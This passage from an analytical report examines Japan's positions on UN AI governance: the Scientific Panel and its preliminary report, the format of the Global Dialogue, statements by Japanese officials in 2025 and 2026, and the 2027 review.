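There is no clear evidence that Japan nominated Matsuo. Jiji Press' *University of Tokyo's Matsuo Recommended for U.N. Panel on AI* reported that Guterres had recommended him from more than 2,600 applicants, but did not mention a nomination by the Japanese government. Nor did the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory's announcement of his appointment. Mexico, by contrast, told the Assembly that it had supported the nomination of its own member, Carlos Coello Coello. Japan may have backed Matsuo without saying so publicly, which the rules allowed.

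### The preliminary report

The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. It covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, security, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Panel said that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with Ressa, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The first full annual report is due in 2027.

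Ressa had told the Assembly at a briefing on 19 June that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree tend to settle near the centre. She also said that there was still time to act and that the Panel was asking governments to do so. This probably complied with the ban on prescribing policy, since she did not tell them which policies to adopt. But it went further than informing governments of scientific findings, which was all Japan had asked the Panel to do.

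In Japan, the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory announced a Japanese translation of the preliminary report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and noted that Matsuo had contributed to the original. The announcement came from a university laboratory and doesn't show what the Ministry thought of the findings.

Japan's silence at UN meetings on the Panel doesn't reveal much either. It was not among the first delegations to speak after the co-chairs' briefing in June, but the meeting had no advance list of speakers, and delegates who wanted to comment pressed a button. A delegation could stay quiet because it was satisfied, others had already made its point, or it had no instructions from its capital. The automatic transcript is also an imperfect record of who said what, and at one point it turns Bengio's name into "Banjo". Even a complete record of the meetings would not include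 anything Japanese diplomats told the co-chairs in private.

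## A global dialogue open to more than governments

Japan described the Dialogue it wanted in the January 2025 statement in which it asked for an independent Panel. Mikanagi said the purpose must be "free and interactive" discussion with all stakeholders, on subjects such as the problems they face and the practices that have worked. Japan wanted the Dialogue held on the margins of an existing multi-stakeholder forum and suggested the Internet Governance Forum.

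### Japan's reasons and the case for an equal say

Mikanagi argued that many organisations already have expertise on AI, so governments needed a two-way exchange that respected their knowledge. For example, a company could describe which safety tests had missed dangerous faults, a regulator could explain what evidence it would accept, and a civil society group could report how a system treats people who speak a minority language. Diplomats meeting alone would hear little of this first-hand.

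The proposal also suited Japan's interests, since a meeting for exchanging good practice doesn't need a treaty text. Sharing a venue with another event would probably cost less, and Japan had already raised the UN's cash shortage.

The G77 and China worry more about which countries shape the rules. In February 2026, the G77 called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries a full part in AI governance and uphold national sovereignty. An open forum can't guarantee that, because a large company can send a dozen specialists while a small island state may have one diplomat who covers AI along with trade and fisheries. In the General Assembly, that state has one vote, the same as the United States.

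Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments answerable to their people must help shape them, according to Japan Today's *AI leaders warn U.N. of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

Equal votes don't give governments technical knowledge, and some governments allow little criticism at home. An equal say also wouldn't secure the affordable finance and technology transfer that the G77 and China want, because the Assembly cannot make rich countries or companies provide them. Japan's model and the G77's conflict mainly when a meeting has to make a decision. Japan's is better for finding out what goes wrong with AI and what helps, and the G77's for deciding what countries owe one another.

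### The format adopted in 2025

UN members avoided that conflict by giving the Dialogue no rules to negotiate. Each session ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, who are ambassadors from different countries. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members chose this format so that every country could take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal negotiation. All 193 member states can attend, along with companies, civil society, academics and engineers.

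This was close to what Japan had asked for. The resolution also attached the Dialogue to an existing event, as Japan had wanted, though not the one it had suggested. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that the resolution placed the first session alongside AI for Good, a yearly summit that the ITU runs in Geneva. This was at most a small setback for Japan, which in 2024 had named both the ITU and the Internet Governance Forum among the bodies that members should use. The ITU and UNESCO later coordinated the first session.

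Japan had less success with the "free and interactive" part. On the first morning in Geneva, the programme gave governments a two-hour plenary and other participants a separate one-hour plenary, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The thematic discussions mixed the two groups more, and each had one co-chair from a government and one from outside. Even there, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the organisers planned a moderated panel followed by remarks from people who had signed up beforehand. A series of prepared remarks leaves little time for participants to respond to each other.

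Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, says non-governmental participants have a formal role but calls the Dialogue only "partly open", with "medium barriers" to taking part meaningfully.

The G77 and China also got part of what they wanted. The Dialogue operates under the authority of the General Assembly, so governments can take part without an invitation from the G7 or another small group. But the G77 and China did not get the comprehensive frameworks they had called for, because the Dialogue results in a co-chairs' summary, which is not binding.

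### Akahori at the launch

Akahori welcomed this format at the launch in New York on 25 September 2025, a month after the Assembly adopted it. He said Japan had taken part "proactively and constructively" in the talks on the resolution. He also said the meeting was very meaningful for Japan because stakeholders were present "in an open UN forum". He did not mention the Internet Governance Forum. He called it essential to work closely with all countries, which moved Japan's language a little closer to the G77's.

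Akahori cited widening inequalities and the faster spread of misinformation as examples of AI's risks. Japan would contribute to cooperation at the UN "under the concept of human security" and would help countries in the Global South build their skills. It was already training government officials, using the Hiroshima AI Process and a programme for developing AI talent.

He then turned to Africa. The previous month, Japan had hosted TICAD9, a conference on African development, where it announced capacity-building support for 30,000 AI professionals. Spread evenly over Africa's 54 UN members, that would be about 550 people per country, which could make a real difference in Malawi but much less of one in Nigeria.

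The pledge is hard to judge because Akahori gave no deadline or budget and didn't say who counts as an AI professional. The term could mean an engineer who completes a degree in machine learning or an official who attends a short course, and Japan could reach 30,000 much more cheaply with short courses. Still, the pledge offered African governments something that the Hiroshima texts do not.

### The first session in Geneva

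The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had spent eight months on consultations, which drew 1,532 written submissions. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* puts attendance at over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. The co-chairs' September summary gives delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The lower figures are safer because they come from the organisers, and the UN uses them too. More than 1,000 companies, civil society groups and other organisations also took part despite the barriers.

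The resolution set seven themes for the Dialogue, and the co-chairs grouped them into four discussions. One, titled "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: interoperability and compatibility of approaches", combined two terms that Japan favours. The others covered AI's opportunities and effects, the gaps between countries, and human rights.

The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and that countries build their own capacity as well as gaining access.
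- Gaps in computing power, connectivity, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

On the last point, Japan and the G77 could both find their own views in the summary. It calls for "inclusive and interoperable approaches" and more coherence among existing initiatives, as quoted in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It also describes the UN, with its universal membership, as "a distinctive convening platform". But these are the co-chairs' own observations, and no government had to approve them. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a blog post from a New York University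 policy institute, also quotes the co-chairs as writing that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which are most of the questions a negotiation would have to settle.

### Onishi's statement and what had changed

Onishi spoke in the part of the programme reserved for governments. He said AI could help to solve social problems, create new value and make industry more competitive. He also warned of misinformation, violations of privacy and intellectual property, and cybersecurity threats, and said these risks were becoming "increasingly complex and serious" with the arrival of highly capable frontier AI (the most advanced models). His answer was a safe, secure and trustworthy AI "ecosystem", by which he meant the technology and the people, skills and safeguards around it.

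Onishi said Japan was helping partners build ecosystems "tailored to the realities of each country and region". He mentioned training, AI safety, joint projects on each country's social problems, and AI that reflects local languages and cultures. This fits the co-chairs' point that access alone is not enough. He did not mention computing power, in which many participants wanted more investment, or the Global Fund for AI that Secretary-General Guterres was pressing for in Geneva.

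He ended by saying that Japan "intends to host the AI Summit at the earliest opportunity". Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put this slightly more firmly in its notice, writing that he announced Japan "would host" one. The notice is wrong to call the Dialogue the first occasion to discuss AI governance at the UN, because Ambassador Yamazaki had discussed it at the Security Council in December 2024.

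Akahori and Onishi both relied on the Hiroshima AI Process, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and help for the Global South. Ten months after Akahori, however, Onishi dropped inequality from the list of risks and added cybersecurity and frontier AI. Onishi also did not repeat the phrase "human security" or the figure of 30,000, although the first full session of the Dialogue would have been a natural place to report how many Africans Japan had trained so far. Onishi mentioned other participants only as partners in Japan's projects, whereas Akahori had called their involvement essential. The European Union argued for this more directly in Geneva, calling the involvement of stakeholders as important as the presence of all UN members (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

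The difference may be partly due to the occasions, since Akahori was addressing a multi-stakeholder meeting about the Dialogue itself and Onishi was addressing a plenary of governments. Japan had also changed prime minister in October 2025. In February 2026 the new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had said in *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit*, sent to a conference in India, that a "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" ecosystem was essential for promoting innovation. Onishi used nearly the same sentence, so he was probably following her position rather than setting out a new one for the UN.

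### Japan's words in autumn 2026

In her first General Assembly speech as prime minister, on 22 September 2026, Takaichi said Japan intended to strengthen cooperation on AI and to hold an AI summit, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi voices support for ICC, rule of law in 1st U.N. speech*. AI was a minor subject in the speech, which also covered Ukraine, North Korea, international courts and reform of the Security Council.

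On the same day, President Donald Trump told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Takaichi could support voluntary cooperation without contradicting him, because Japan has never asked the UN to control AI. In her speech, she also avoided criticising American sanctions on the Japanese president of the International Criminal Court.

France convened a Security Council meeting on AI the next day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, called the dangers "real and imminent". The Reuters report of the meeting mentions no Japanese speaker. Japan's two-year term on the Council had ended in December 2024, and countries outside the Council speak only if it invites them, so Japan's absence from the report is weak evidence about its policy.

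Speaking online at a French-hosted meeting on AI security on 9 November, Takaichi named loss of control over AI and the use of AI in cyberattacks as security challenges, as Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*. Neither Akahori nor Onishi had mentioned loss of control at the UN, and it does not appear in resolution 78/265.

Japan's prime minister did not sign the meeting's closing document, according to Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026). The German headline presents this as declining to agree to international rules. That would fit Japan's preference for guidelines, but governments also decline to sign because they object to a single passage or want more time, so not signing is weak evidence of a wider refusal.

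The summit still had no public date in November, when Takaichi again spoke of "an early date". Onishi had discussed it in Geneva with representatives of other governments, including those of Britain, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. His phrase "the AI Summit" suggests that Japan wants to host one of the summits in the series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Those summits take place outside the UN, and the host has a large say over the guests and the agenda. Takaichi linked Japan's plan to the "free and open Indo-Pacific", a Japanese foreign policy that many analysts see as a response to China's growing power. As host, Japan could have more influence than it has in the Dialogue, but the G77 would not get the equal say it wants.

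### The second Dialogue and the 2027 review

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That forum is also multi-stakeholder, so the UN has again followed Japan's idea of using an existing event, though again not the one Japan suggested. On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs.

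The new co-chairs have a harder job than their predecessors because, as well as running the Dialogue, they must hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into the high-level review of the Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation dates to September 2027 and the Ministry expects "from autumn 2027 onward".

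The format of the Dialogue postponed the choice between the two models, and these consultations bring it back. Companies and civil society can influence the text through the Dialogue and by lobbying, but agreeing on it is up to governments. This is closer to what the G77 and China wanted. For Japan, the outcome will depend partly on how much of the stakeholder discussion the co-chairs include in the text, and on whether "common understandings" remain general principles or become specific expectations of governments.

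In January 2025, Japan asked members to settle the Dialogue's mandate by consensus. If they apply the same rule to the common understandings, Japan could hold out for language on interoperability and existing initiatives. Any other government could also block the text, including the United States, which voted against the Panel's membership.
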